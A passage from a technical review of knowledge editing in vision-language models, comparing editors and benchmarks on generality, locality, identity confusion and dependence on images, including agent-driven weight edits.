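MEND offers the best balance in this model. The researchers had trained its helper network on edits to other CulturalBind concepts, so it did not have to learn how to update the model from a single photograph, as plain fine-tuning does. The advantage did not hold in Gemma 3, where MEND reached only 62.7% image generality, practically the same as fine-tuning the last layer (62.4%).

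### Questions that build on the edit

Portability was low for every editor and model, between 7% and 28%, on both encyclopedic questions about the pictured thing and text-only questions about its appearance.

Editing the projector cannot change the answer to a text-only question, because there is no image, so its text portability scores must also be the unedited models' scores. These baselines are 15.7% for Qwen3-VL 4B, 21.3% for Qwen3-VL 8B and 22.0% for Gemma 3. No editor beat them by more than 0.1 points, so learning to name a nadaswaram in a photograph did not improve these models' ability to describe one. WISE trained on text questions fell to 7.2% in the smallest model.

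Accuracy on the encyclopedic questions has a fairly low ceiling. Even when the question named the concept and came without an image, Qwen3-VL 4B answered 32% correctly and Gemma 3 answered 43%. An edit that made recognition perfect would still leave the smaller model unable to answer most of these questions.

Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a sample of answers before and after editing. Across all three models and both kinds of question, their counts add up to 236 corrected answers, 198 damaged ones and 2,290 that stayed the same, a net gain of about 1.4%. One explanation they suggest for the image-question results is that the edited model may recognize what is pictured in layers too late for it to look up the fact.

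### Up to 250 edits in a row

A model that has to learn many concepts needs to keep its earlier edits. Nikandrou and colleagues applied 10 to 250 edits in succession, in five random orders. They left out IKE because it cannot accumulate edits, and MEND because its helper network fits only the original weights.

Average scores dropped sharply within the first 50 edits. Between 50 and 200 edits, no editor consistently led, and at 250, the average for fine-tuning the last layer fell to nearly zero in both Qwen models. GRACE's average looked stable only because it includes locality, which stays high for an editor that does almost nothing, however many edits it receives.

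To find out whether models forgot old edits or never learned the new ones, the researchers compared the earliest and latest quarter of the edits in Qwen3-VL 4B:

| Editor | Edit success, earliest (%) | Edit success, latest (%) | Image generality, earliest (%) | Image generality, latest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 8.8 | 53.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 19.2 | 54.4 | 10.4 | 35.2 |
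| WISE, trained on text questions | 29.6 | 24.8 | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| WISE, trained on image questions | 29.6 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

Fine-tuning fails mainly because the model loses earlier edits. WISE performs about equally badly on old and new edits, which Nikandrou and colleagues attribute to interference between edits. The 54.4% result for the last layer is hard to reconcile with a collapse to nearly zero, so the two results may come from different runs.

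For recent edits to the last layer, image generality is 65% of edit success, close to the 63% for single edits. A long series of edits to that layer therefore seems to make some edits fail entirely rather than work on fewer images.

### Near-perfect scores on entity benchmarks

On VLKEB, Huang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and editor, and 27 scored above 93% for image generality. Two of the three exceptions came from fine-tuning the visual part of the model, which scored 62.3% in Qwen-VL and 82.4% in mPLUG-Owl2. This fits the weak results for the projector in CulturalBind. Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the quality of the vision encoder, which gives similar vectors to similar images. They also chose similar image pairs, which must have helped.

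For many editors, the edit also spread far beyond the entity. In LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning the language model gave 99.3% image generality and 29.2% image locality. For SERAC, the figures were 99.9% and 1.9%, so the model changed nearly every answer about similar-looking pictures of other entities. An editor can get a perfect image-generality score this way without distinguishing the entity from anything else. MEND is the exception, with 99.5% image generality and 90.1% image locality, so it carried an entity edit to a second photograph without changing most other answers.

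The scoring method probably raises the scores further. Unedited models averaged 36.8% on VLKEB's portability questions, apparently because they got credit for tokens that are easy to predict from the text. Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing in text models raises the scores of weak editors most, which pushes all editors towards the top of the scale. GRACE's score of 4.6% on CulturalBind suggests that CulturalBind's scoring gives little such partial credit.

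In MMKE-Bench, edit success was much lower, but image generality was still close to it. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5's last layer gave 49.5% edit success and 49.3% image generality for entities, and 48.3% and 47.5% for gestures and other visual categories. Du and colleagues conclude that the models extract features that stay the same across images of the same thing. That may be right, but an edited model whose answers didn't depend on the image would show the same pattern, because both tests use the same question and answer. Image locality was only 16% to 18% in these experiments.

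Projector fine-tuning in LLaVA-1.5 again did worse on a second image for visual categories, falling from 51.4% on the edited image to 40.7% on another one, but it did not drop for entities. This is some evidence that categories are harder for this editor even within one benchmark. The comparison across benchmarks is much less clear because VLKEB and CulturalBind differ in their models, scoring, target answers and selection of images. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap between 99% and 63% for last-layer fine-tuning to the difference between entities and categories.

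### Test images made from explanations

Qiu and colleagues developed ReasonEdit for questions that take some reasoning, such as what material the stick on a woman's shoulder is made of. The user supplies the correct answer, "bamboo", and explains it in a few sentences, for example that the stick looks firm but flexible. ReasonEdit stores the answer and each sentence with an encoding of the relevant image and text, without changing the model's weights. When a new question comes in, it adds the closest stored sentences to the prompt.

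To test other images, Qiu and colleagues again used generated pictures, but added the human explanation to each caption so that the pictures would be more likely to include the details needed for the answer. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX each made two pictures per caption. The researchers used Qwen3-VL 8B to check whether each picture matched its description, and regenerated failures up to three times before discarding them.

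This procedure may also have made some questions easier. On FVQA, one of the two datasets, the unedited models answered incorrectly for every original image, because the researchers had selected only such cases, but they answered correctly for 47% to 52% of the generated images. An image-generality score of 50% on that dataset therefore shows no effect of the edit. On the other dataset, A-OKVQA, the unedited models scored only 10% to 15% on the generated images.

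GRACE scored 82% and 84% on these tests in Qwen3-VL 4B, compared with 4.6% for the same model in CulturalBind. The high baseline can't fully explain the difference, because GRACE did just as well on A-OKVQA. Generated pictures may resemble the originals more closely, and choosing from four options is easier than producing a rare name. The two groups may also have used different thresholds for how close a new input must be before GRACE applies an edit. Whatever the cause, an image-generality score depends on the test and the settings at least as much as on the editor.

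ReasonEdit reached 91% to 98% image generality with 85% to 95% locality. For a harder test, Qiu and colleagues asked the model about each statement in the explanation, collected the ones it failed to recognise, and generated new scenes in which those statements were true but everything else could differ. On the original question, ReasonEdit scored 92% to 99% in these scenes and GRACE scored 54% to 71%. Storing only the answers lowered ReasonEdit's score to between 67% and 75%, so much of the benefit comes from the explanations. This success differs from that of a weight edit because the model receives the relevant facts as text and need not learn a new visual category.

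In one of their side experiments, storing encodings from a vision layer made edits carry over well to reworded questions but poorly to altered images. The pattern reversed when they used a language layer. Nikandrou and colleagues found a similar difference between fine-tuning the projector and fine-tuning the last layer, although they changed weights rather than looking up stored sentences.

Li and colleagues also point to later layers. After edits to LLaVA-1.5, they found the strongest edit-related responses in the later language layers, where the responses of visual tokens and answer words peaked together. This correlation does not show that editing those layers makes an edit carry over to other images of the same thing.

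### Inserting a concept into the image vectors

In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) tried to make LLaVA-1.5 mention something absent from the photograph, such as a giraffe in a snowy street, to see what a model needs in order to report an object. The method changes no weights but alters or replaces the vectors for the patches that cover an existing object, just before the projector turns them into visual tokens.

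Many methods for steering models treat a concept as one direction in the space of internal vectors. But the patches of a real giraffe differ from one another, since some show the neck and others a leg. Bhattacharjee therefore described each concept by a distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and the four directions $u_i$ along which its patch vectors vary most. Each replaced patch gets its own random sample:

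$$x = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\varepsilon_i\,u_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $u_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sample is then scaled to the length of the vector it replaces. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the whole description takes 20 kilobytes.

| Change to the patches (150 images) | Captions that name the new object (%) |
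| --- | --- |
| Mean vector, repeated at every patch | 2.0 |
| Best single direction, added to the existing vectors | 32.0 |
| Vectors copied from a real object in another image | 50.0 |
| Samples from the concept's distribution | 59.3 |

Success depended on the kind of variation added to the mean. Unstructured noise raised the success rate only to 13.3%, and variation averaged over all 73 concepts raised it to 36.0%. The effect was also specific to the inserted object. When Bhattacharjee asked directly whether that object was in the image, the model answered yes in 88.0% of cases, up from 2.0%, but it answered yes about an unrelated absent object in only 5.3%. Removing an object was easier than inserting one, in that a single direction was enough to remove it from 39.3% of captions, compared with 0.7% for a random direction.

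LLaVA already recognises these common objects, so the experiment does not teach it a new category. Vectors from one real object worked half the time, and mixing vectors from four objects raised this to 59.3%. This suggests that a single image contains more of the necessary information than one might expect, and that most of the useful variation is among the patches of one object, with less coming from differences between objects.

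The result raises concern about edits that push many image vectors in the same direction, as a simple change to the projector might. It applies less clearly to MultEdit, which targets the phrase that refers to the picture. VisEdit makes a separate addition for each visual token, so it can reproduce some of the variation between patches.

A distribution estimated from four images worked almost as well as one estimated from twelve (56.0% against 59.3%). It doesn't follow that a few extra photographs would help a weight edit as much. CulturalBind has about three images per concept, enough to edit with two and test on the third.

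## A new recognition or only a new label

After an edit, a model can put the new name on every photograph of a person and still treat the photographs as pictures of someone else. Wu and colleagues built EC-Bench to detect this. Its counterfactual edits rename what a photograph shows, for example from Jack Webb to Joseph Cotten, both actors. A model that now recognises Cotten should give Cotten's place of death when asked where the man in the picture died. It should also still identify Jack Webb correctly in questions without a picture, because the edit concerned only a photograph.

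### Tests of the old and the new identity

EC-Bench has 1,545 edits, and Wu's group applied each one separately to the original model. Besides the usual measures, they ran three tests:

- Confusion: the question names the old entity and comes without an image, as in "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The score counts the wrong answer "Joseph Cotten", so it should stay low.
- Old binding: the model sees the edited photograph and chooses which role made the man famous, Joe Friday (Webb) or Holly Martins (Cotten). The score counts Webb's role, so it should fall.
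- New binding: the model sees the photograph and answers an open question about the man, such as where he died. The score counts the facts about Cotten, so it should rise.

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent. Its language-model layers run from 0 to 31.

| Editor and edit site | Edit success | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Image locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
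| Unedited model | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND, projector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 | 48.1 |
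| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 14.4 |

Fine-tuning the last layer gave 99.4% edit success but raised confusion from 26.1% to 99.1%. The model had learned to call the man in the photograph Joseph Cotten, and it gave the same name when asked in plain text who Jack Webb was. In all four models tested, confusion rose with every editor except those that changed only the visual side.

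Wu and colleagues conclude that most edits don't change recognition but add a false link between the two people. On this account, the model still recognizes Webb, then follows the link and outputs Cotten's name. The new-binding score is consistent with this account. It fell from 40.4% to 33.7% after last-layer fine-tuning, so the edited model used facts about Cotten no more often than before.

### How far the scores can be trusted

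The unedited model scores 26.1% on confusion because the scores are teacher-forced and give partial credit for easy tokens. For example, one edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, so a model gets credit for predicting "County" whichever name it predicts next.

A rough correction is to suppose that an edit fully confuses a share $p$ of the entities and leaves the rest at the unedited level:

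$$\text{score} = 26.1 + 73.9\,p$$

On this assumption, last-layer fine-tuning confuses 99% of entities, SERAC 67%, IKE 55% and fine-tuning at layer 5 about 26%. The intermediate figures are uncertain because an edit can also make a few tokens more likely without changing any whole answer.

Teacher forcing does not account for the 99.1% itself. If every token of "Joseph Cotten" is the model's first choice given the tokens before it, the model will also write "Joseph Cotten" when it generates freely, as long as it always takes its first choice. With targets of up to five tokens, an average of 99.1% means that at most 4.5% of answers contain an error.

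The old-binding test is harder to interpret because the old entity's fact is always option A, so a model biased towards answering "A" scores high regardless of the image. A complete change of identity should bring the score close to 0%, and guessing gives about 50%. The 51.2% after projector fine-tuning could therefore mean that half the edits worked, or that the model can no longer clearly identify who is in the picture. Wu's group also note that new-binding scores are generally below old-binding scores, and infer that the model still recognises the old entity first. But the old-binding test is a choice between two options and the new-binding test is an open question, so the two scores are not on the same scale.

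A more serious gap is the lack of a text question about a third person. If the edited model also says that Humphrey Bogart is Joseph Cotten, it has learned to answer that type of question with "Joseph Cotten", not to link Cotten to Webb in particular. Fang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar control with photographs in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* They edited facts such as the author of a pictured book, then asked the same question about a picture of a different book. LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly in 6.5% of cases after fine-tuning and 14.4% after MEND, even though MEND preserved 86% of its answers to unrelated image questions. Much of the confusion in EC-Bench may likewise come from overfitting to the question.

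### Moving the edit to an earlier layer

Fine-tuning at all three sites gave edit success above 99%, but confusion was 99.1% at layer 31, 45.1% at layer 5 and 26.1% at the projector. When Wu's group tried more layers, confusion stayed fairly flat over the first few, began to climb in the middle of the model and rose steeply towards the end. They suggest that confusion starts to climb at the point where the model has identified the entity. Edits before that point would affect recognition, while later edits would affect the model's output about an entity it has already recognised.

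Overlapping keys could produce the same curve. In the last layer, just before the first word of the answer, the unedited model is about to output "Jack Webb" whether the question came with a photograph or with the name. The two keys are probably similar there, so an edit that changes one answer to "Joseph Cotten" also changes the other. At layer 5, the model's representations of the two questions are still quite different. Measuring the key overlap at each layer would test this explanation, which doesn't require a stored link between the two men.

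An edit to the projector can't affect answers to text-only questions, so confusion stays exactly at the unedited level. This helps anyone who wants to protect text answers, but it isn't evidence that the edit changed recognition.

Moving the edit helped much less with the new identity. In LLaVA, the new-binding score rose from 40.4% to about 54% for the best sites, and projector fine-tuning changed most answers about similar pictures of other entities. In Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4, the edit installed the new name but almost nothing that depends on it. Fine-tuning the end of Qwen-VL's vision encoder gave 100% edit success, but the new-binding score rose only from 31.7% to 32.1%, and image locality was 4%. Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4's Q-Former raised the new-binding score only from 38.1% to 39.5%. The published row for MEND in MiniGPT-4's Q-Former is omitted here because it repeats the fine-tuning row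 digit for digit, probably through a copying error.

An edit on the visual side can also attach the new answer to the wrong part of the picture. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Waterbird-Edit, a set of bird pictures in which the bird's habitat label is independent of the background. When the background was changed but the bird was kept, some edited answers changed too. The paper's own editor, VICE, stores edits in an external memory and shows the model worked visual examples that bring out the relevant evidence. This made the model's answers much less sensitive to the background.

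### Recognising an entity too late to use it

A low new-binding score doesn't prove that recognition stayed the same, because the unedited LLaVA also has trouble using what it recognises. Venhoff and colleagues showed this by comparing each of 14 VLMs with its own language model. They had each VLM name the main entity in a picture and discarded the pictures it got wrong. They then asked a factual question about the entity, once with the picture and once with only the name.

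Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture than with the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions from the picture, while its language backbone answered 30% from the name. The 13-billion-parameter version dropped from 44% to 28%. Gemma-3-12B answered 40% both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures, at 53% against 49%.

Venhoff's group attribute LLaVA's loss in factual recall to its late recognition of what an image shows. The model forms a representation of someone such as Joseph Cotten only after the early MLP layers that would have supplied his place of death.

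Even an edit that made LLaVA truly recognise Cotten might therefore score poorly on new binding. A fair baseline would be the unedited model's score on the same question about a real photograph of Cotten, and only a score below that would count against the edit.

Timing is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, copying LLaVA's own later representations of the image back into earlier layers should recover much of the lost accuracy. It recovered only 13%, less than the 16% recovered by copying the backbone's MLP outputs to random positions. One possible reason is that LLaVA's internal vectors for an image differ from those for a name, so the early layers can't use the image vectors even when they receive them in time.

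Venhoff's group also asked the models to reason in words before answering. Once a model has written down the entity's name, the name passes through all the layers like any other text. Accuracy rose from 28% to 37% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B, which closed Pixtral's gap. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse. Written reasoning would probably help an edited model too, since a model that first writes "Joseph Cotten" can then recall facts about Cotten. But it would also help if the edit had changed only the label, so a new-binding test that allows written reasoning can't distinguish a new label from a new recognition.

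### When a fact should change in text as well

An edit to a fact, unlike an identity edit, should change the model's text answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such edits in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*. One edit gave the plant *Abutilon theophrasti* the false common name "Rydberg's penstemon". The model should then use the new name both when it is shown a photograph of the plant and when a question mentions only the Latin name. Often it changed its answer for the photograph but not for the text-only question, which the researchers call editing decoupling failure.

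To find the cause, they ranked neurons by how much each adds directly to the answer, the same kind of score that Pan, Cao and colleagues used. They did this for questions that gave the entity's name, its picture, or both. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for the name and for the picture had an overlap of 0.018, where 1 means identical sets, and the top 1,000 had an overlap of 0.022. The sets for the picture alone and for the picture with the name overlapped by 0.93. They conclude that the model keeps the fact in two separate pathways, so an edit made with images reaches only one of them. In Qwen-VL, the name and picture sets overlapped by about 0.3, so the separation is much weaker there.

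A low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Cao and colleagues found that in a text-only model, most facts share only about 3% of their neurons across different wordings. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons changed when an image was added, even when the question still named the entity. The new top neurons may respond to any image, which a blank picture would test.

One published example suggests this. When InstructBLIP was given an image with a question about an Angora rabbit's country of origin, its top neuron promoted words such as "hole", "golf" and "course". Without the image, the top neuron promoted "England" and "Australia". In LLaVA, the top neuron for the named rabbit was the same with and without the image, and it promoted "country".

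The remedy, DECODE, edits the two sets of neurons in turn. It takes the top 20 or 40 neurons for each kind of question and adds a learned vector $z_u$ to the stored vector $w_u$ of each neuron $u$:

$$\tilde{w}_u = w_u + z_u$$

One stage trains the text neurons' vectors on text-only questions, and the other trains the image neurons' vectors on image questions. A penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions. The table compares DECODE with fine-tuning and with FiNE, which also edits selected neurons but doesn't separate them by type of question. The models generated all answers freely, and only exact matches counted as correct. Locality here is the similarity between outputs before and after the edit.

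| Model | Editor | Success, text (%) | Success, image (%) | Locality, text | Locality, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| InstructBLIP | DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 46.1 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
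| LLaVA-1.5 | DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 68.5 | 93.9 |

DECODE clearly fixes FiNE's weakness on text questions in InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. FiNE had little of this weakness in LLaVA, where DECODE's main benefit is that it changes other answers less. Plain fine-tuning shows no decoupling failure, but its locality suggests that it makes the model give the new answer to nearly every question. That would also explain why fine-tuning changes text answers in EC-Bench, where they should stay the same. SERAC scored only about 27% on text questions, but it does not change the model's weights, so its failure is not evidence about where the model stores facts.

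The separate results for DECODE's two stages are also evidence against two fully separate pathways. In InstructBLIP, the image stage alone, trained only on image questions, brought text success to 86.7%, and the text stage then raised it to 96.3%. An edit to the "image" neurons therefore also works quite well on text questions, despite the overlap of 0.018.

Fu and colleagues describe two ways in which DECODE fails. When they edited the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler, the top text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker". It was more related to words that begin with "war" than to birds, so the edit failed. In other cases, the model can't reliably identify "the bird in the image". The ranking then selects neurons with no particular connection to that bird, and the edit fails for both text and image questions.

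### Text edits tested on photographs

Text is much easier to collect than suitable photographs, so it would be convenient to edit a fact in text and have the change appear in image questions. Fang and colleagues tested this on 1,324 edits. One text edit makes William Gibson the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, and the test shows the book and asks who wrote it. The last column shows how often LLaVA-1.5 still answered correctly when the picture showed a different subject:

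| Editor | Edit success, text question (%) | Edit success, image question (%) | Correct for another subject, image (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |

ROME's score fell from 97.8% to 30.6%. This is expected because ROME ties the new fact to the key at the last word of the subject's name, and the image question doesn't contain the name. For the edit to work, LLaVA would have to produce a similar key from the picture by the edited layer. Models that recognise pictures in early layers, such as Gemma 3, might therefore transfer text edits better. Fang's group tested only LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, so this remains a prediction.

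Fine-tuning may seem to transfer almost perfectly only because the edited model says "William Gibson" for any book. The last column shows that it often gave wrong answers about other subjects too. In an analysis of which neurons matter for each step, the fine-tuned model also relied less on the neurons that identify the picture than the model edited with ROME did.

The same analysis compared the important neurons for the text question with those for the image question. ROME's edits carried over in 75.7% of cases where at least 15% of the image question's important neurons also mattered for the text question, but in only 1.5% of cases where 5% or less did. This is a much stronger relation between location and success than tracing gave for edits in text models. However, some of the reported overlaps were measured after editing. If the grouping used those, successful transfer could have caused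 the overlap, since a model that gives the same answer to both questions probably uses some of the same neurons.

### Text edits tested on generated images

In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text edit also changes the pictures a model generates. For example, if a model's text output describes apples as blue after an edit, its picture of an apple should also be blue. They edited facts in three models that produce both text and images, using MEMIT and two related methods, and had a larger VLM judge the pictures.

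Text edits succeeded in up to 92% of cases for one kind of fact, but the best overall score for pictures was 18.5%. The model and editor with that score succeeded in 76.3% of cases in text, so about one in four edits that worked in text also worked for pictures. Part of the gap comes from the lenient text test, which checks only the first token of the answer. When the same model had to state the fact in a longer explanation, it did so in 53.2% of cases.

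Asking the model to write down what it knows before it draws helped in every case, but the best score rose from 9.7% to 28.3% in Ovis-U1 and only from 18.5% to 19.3% in BLIP3o-4B. Ovis-U1 has a fixed projection between the language model and the image generator that seems to filter out most of what the edit changes. In a sample of 100 cases, the edit alone shifted the generator's input by a cosine distance of 0.018, and writing the fact down first increased the shift to 0.154. BLIP3o-4B compresses any text into a fixed number of vectors, which may be why writing the fact down increased the shift less there, from 0.031 to 0.064. LLaVA also made better use of edited knowledge on factual questions once it had put that knowledge into words.

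### Agents that rewrite a model's weights

In November 2026, several groups had AI agents edit the weights of small VLMs without gradient training. Each agent read the weights, calculated a change and tested it. The agents could choose almost any edit site, so their results are a useful check on whether small weight edits can improve what a model recognises.

Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B in twelve runs across six tasks, with final tests on private data. The largest gain was in reading English documents, where the character error rate fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The model's first token had usually committed it to writing HTML, which the reference answers did not use, and the edit corrected this. On English handwriting, the word error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while the character error rate barely changed. The reference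 transcriptions put a space before each punctuation mark, and Claude's edit made the model do the same.

Arabic handwriting was the best test of recognition, because the model reads the script badly. The agent calculated that the correct token had a probability of 0.269, and that the best possible boost to the model's first choice would raise this only to 0.30. Its better edit cut the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the model write more consistently what it could already partly read. The run with a larger budget raised the error rate to 0.90. The one edit to the projector reduced accuracy at every level of difficulty, and no changes to the projector or vision encoder were kept in any run.

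In visual mathematics, the agent shortened the model's replies so more of them fit a 256-token limit. This helped on the practice questions, but accuracy on the private test fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other. Hennara and colleagues conclude that the edits changed how the model writes but hardly changed what it reads. They tested only one model and one agent, with two runs per task, so they can't rule out that another edit could do better. Ordinary training teaches small VLMs to read Arabic, so the limit is not simply the model's size.

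The results of Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Keel*, look more favourable at first. Agents running GPT-6 Astra edited two Qwen3.5 models that often got stuck repeating themselves until they ran out of tokens. Average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 56.1% in the 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 65.2% to 72.3% in the 2-billion-parameter one.

Only part of this comes from Keel's own edits. The smaller model started from weights that an earlier agent had edited, which scored 55.0%. The larger model also used budget forcing, a rule that stops the reasoning near the token limit and prompts for an answer, and budget forcing alone reached 71.3%. Keel therefore improved on the best alternative by about one percentage point in the larger model and about half a point in the smaller one, where the earlier edit with budget forcing scored 55.5%.

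The selected edits started from the original weights and changed only the output matrices of attention layers, mostly in the middle of the model. They left the vision encoder and the MLPs unchanged. The edits worked by removing loops. Fan and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey one and found that, once the smaller model was in a loop, the picture no longer affected what it wrote. With fewer loops, the model therefore uses the picture more often, but there is little sign that it recognises more in it. On POPE, a benchmark made up only of questions about whether an object is present in a picture, the smaller model scored 86.5% originally and 86.7% with Keel.

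## Damage to other knowledge and to the use of the image

Locality scores depend on which unrelated questions the testers ask, and many testers pick them at random from another dataset. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, for example, uses prompts unrelated to the edited fact. Such prompts are an easy test because their keys probably overlap little with the edited key.

An input to a VLM can resemble the edited example in its question, its image or both. An edit that changes the colour a model gives for a boy's shoes might also change its answer to the same question about another boy, or to a different question about the same boy. Testing the model with random questions about random pictures does not check for either of these changes.

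### The edited question with another picture

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, built De-VQA to test inputs like these. Suppose an edit changes the answer to "What color are the boy's shoes?" from "green" to "black" for one photograph. De-VQA adds three questions: a similar one and an unrelated one, each with its own photograph, and another unrelated one without a photograph. Each of the four questions can be paired with any of the three photographs or with none, which makes 16 inputs. One is the edit, and two are the usual tests of image and text locality. The other 13 fall into three groups, and Han and colleagues test seven of these 13 inputs.

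The score in the seven new tests is the share of answers that differ from the edit's target ("black" in this example). The table shows MiniGPT-4's results on visual questions from MMEdit after single edits to the last three layers of its language model. The last column shows results for the remedy Han and colleagues propose, a version of MEND with an extra training loss.

| Test | Question | Image | MEND (%) | MEND with extra loss (%) |
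| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual image locality | Unrelated | Its own | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| Usual text locality | Unrelated | None | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Random-image | Edited | Unrelated | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| Random-image | Unrelated | Edited | 84.0 | 68.4 |
| No-image | Edited | None | 8.5 | 76.0 |
| No-image | Similar | None | 23.0 | 88.0 |
| Consistent-image | Edited | From the similar question | 1.0 | 52.0 |
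| Consistent-image | Similar | Edited | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| Consistent-image | Similar | Its own | 82.8 | 81.4 |

MEND does well on the usual tests, but when the edited question came with an unrelated picture, the model still gave the edited answer 97% of the time. Han and colleagues use the term "transient blindness" for this tendency to follow the text and ignore the image when a question resembles the edited one. The term is slightly misleading, because the weight change is permanent and the tests give no sign that the problem goes away.

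LiveEdit, which stores edits in small expert modules and selects among them for each input, did even worse on some tests, scoring 0.5% on the edited question with an unrelated picture and 0% with no picture.

De-VQA can both overstate and understate the damage. It counts the edit's target answer as a failure even when that answer is correct, as "black" might be for a similar question about the edited picture, such as "What color are the shoes of this boy?" It counts any other answer as a pass, even a new mistake. *KLOD* measured how much of the damage in a text model came from the edited answer replacing other answers. In one setting, this accounted for only 19 of the 98 points by which locality fell short of perfect. If VLMs behave similarly, De-VQA misses most of the changed answers.

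The results on VLKEB also suggest that the model does not ignore images completely. With an unrelated picture, MiniGPT-4 again gave the edited answer to about 95% of the edited questions, but it never did so without a picture, so it needed an image, though almost any image was enough.

Text models use similar shortcuts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example in which a model edited with a statement of the form "X is not Y" then completes "X is" with Y.

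### Which tokens the answer depends on

To look for a cause, Han and colleagues traced which tokens influence the answer. They started with the last token in the last layer and scored how much that layer's attention contributed to the token's vector. If the score was high enough, they added the tokens with the largest attention weights to a list, then repeated the step for those tokens one layer down. At each layer, they divided the total score of the visual tokens by the total score of the text tokens.

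Below layer 20, editing barely changed this ratio. In the edited layers at the top of the model, MEND greatly lowered it, so the answer depended more on the text.

As a check, they hid all tokens not on the list. Doing this in the top four layers preserved 87% to 95% of the model's performance, but in BLIP-2, extending it to the top eight layers preserved only 56% on the MMEdit questions. The list is therefore fairly reliable for the top layers, which are the ones that matter here.

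They also found that MEND changed the model's outputs at text positions 13 to 47 times as much as at image positions. This is weaker evidence, because nothing later in the model uses the last layer's output at an image position. Key overlap could explain the same behaviour, because by the last three layers the edited question may produce a similar key whatever image comes with it.

### Training the editor to keep using the image

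Han and colleagues added a loss to the training of MEND's helper network. The loss penalises changes in the model's output probabilities for three kinds of input: the edited question with an unrelated image, the edited question without an image, and a similar question with its own image.

Those three kinds also appear among the seven tests, so some improvement was to be expected, but scores rose on other inputs too. When the edited question was paired with the similar question's picture, the score rose from 1% to 52% in MiniGPT-4, but only from 6% to 25% in BLIP-2. Edit success in MiniGPT-4 hardly changed, at 99.4%. The harm to ordinary image locality is unclear, because locality is 69% in three of the published tables and 89% in a fourth. Even with the new loss, the model gave the edited answer for more than a third of unrelated pictures.

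Han and colleagues also used ordinary MEND to edit the Q-Former, which is part of the projector, instead of the language model. In MiniGPT-4, this raised the score for the edited question with an unrelated picture from 3% to 94.5%, but lowered the score for an unrelated question about the edited picture from 84% to 20%. So the edit depended on the picture and hardly at all on the question. Edit success and generality also fell by more than 20 points.

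### Changing one object and leaving the others

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this second kind of damage. Its benchmark, FGVEdit, has 11,112 edits involving pictures with several objects. If an edit changes how the model identifies an object in the sky from a bird to a kite, its answer to "What is the man holding the string of?" should also change, but its answer about the colour of his shirt should not.

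Each edit changes the answer to the first question about a picture. GPT-4o-mini sorted the remaining questions by whether that change would also alter their answers. It did this once with the picture and once without, and the benchmark favours questions that it could not sort from the text alone.

The main score, specificity, is the average of the share of affected questions that the edited model answers correctly and the share of unaffected questions whose answers stay the same.

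| Editor | Text locality, BLIP-2 (%) | Specificity, BLIP-2 (%) | Specificity, MiniGPT-4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
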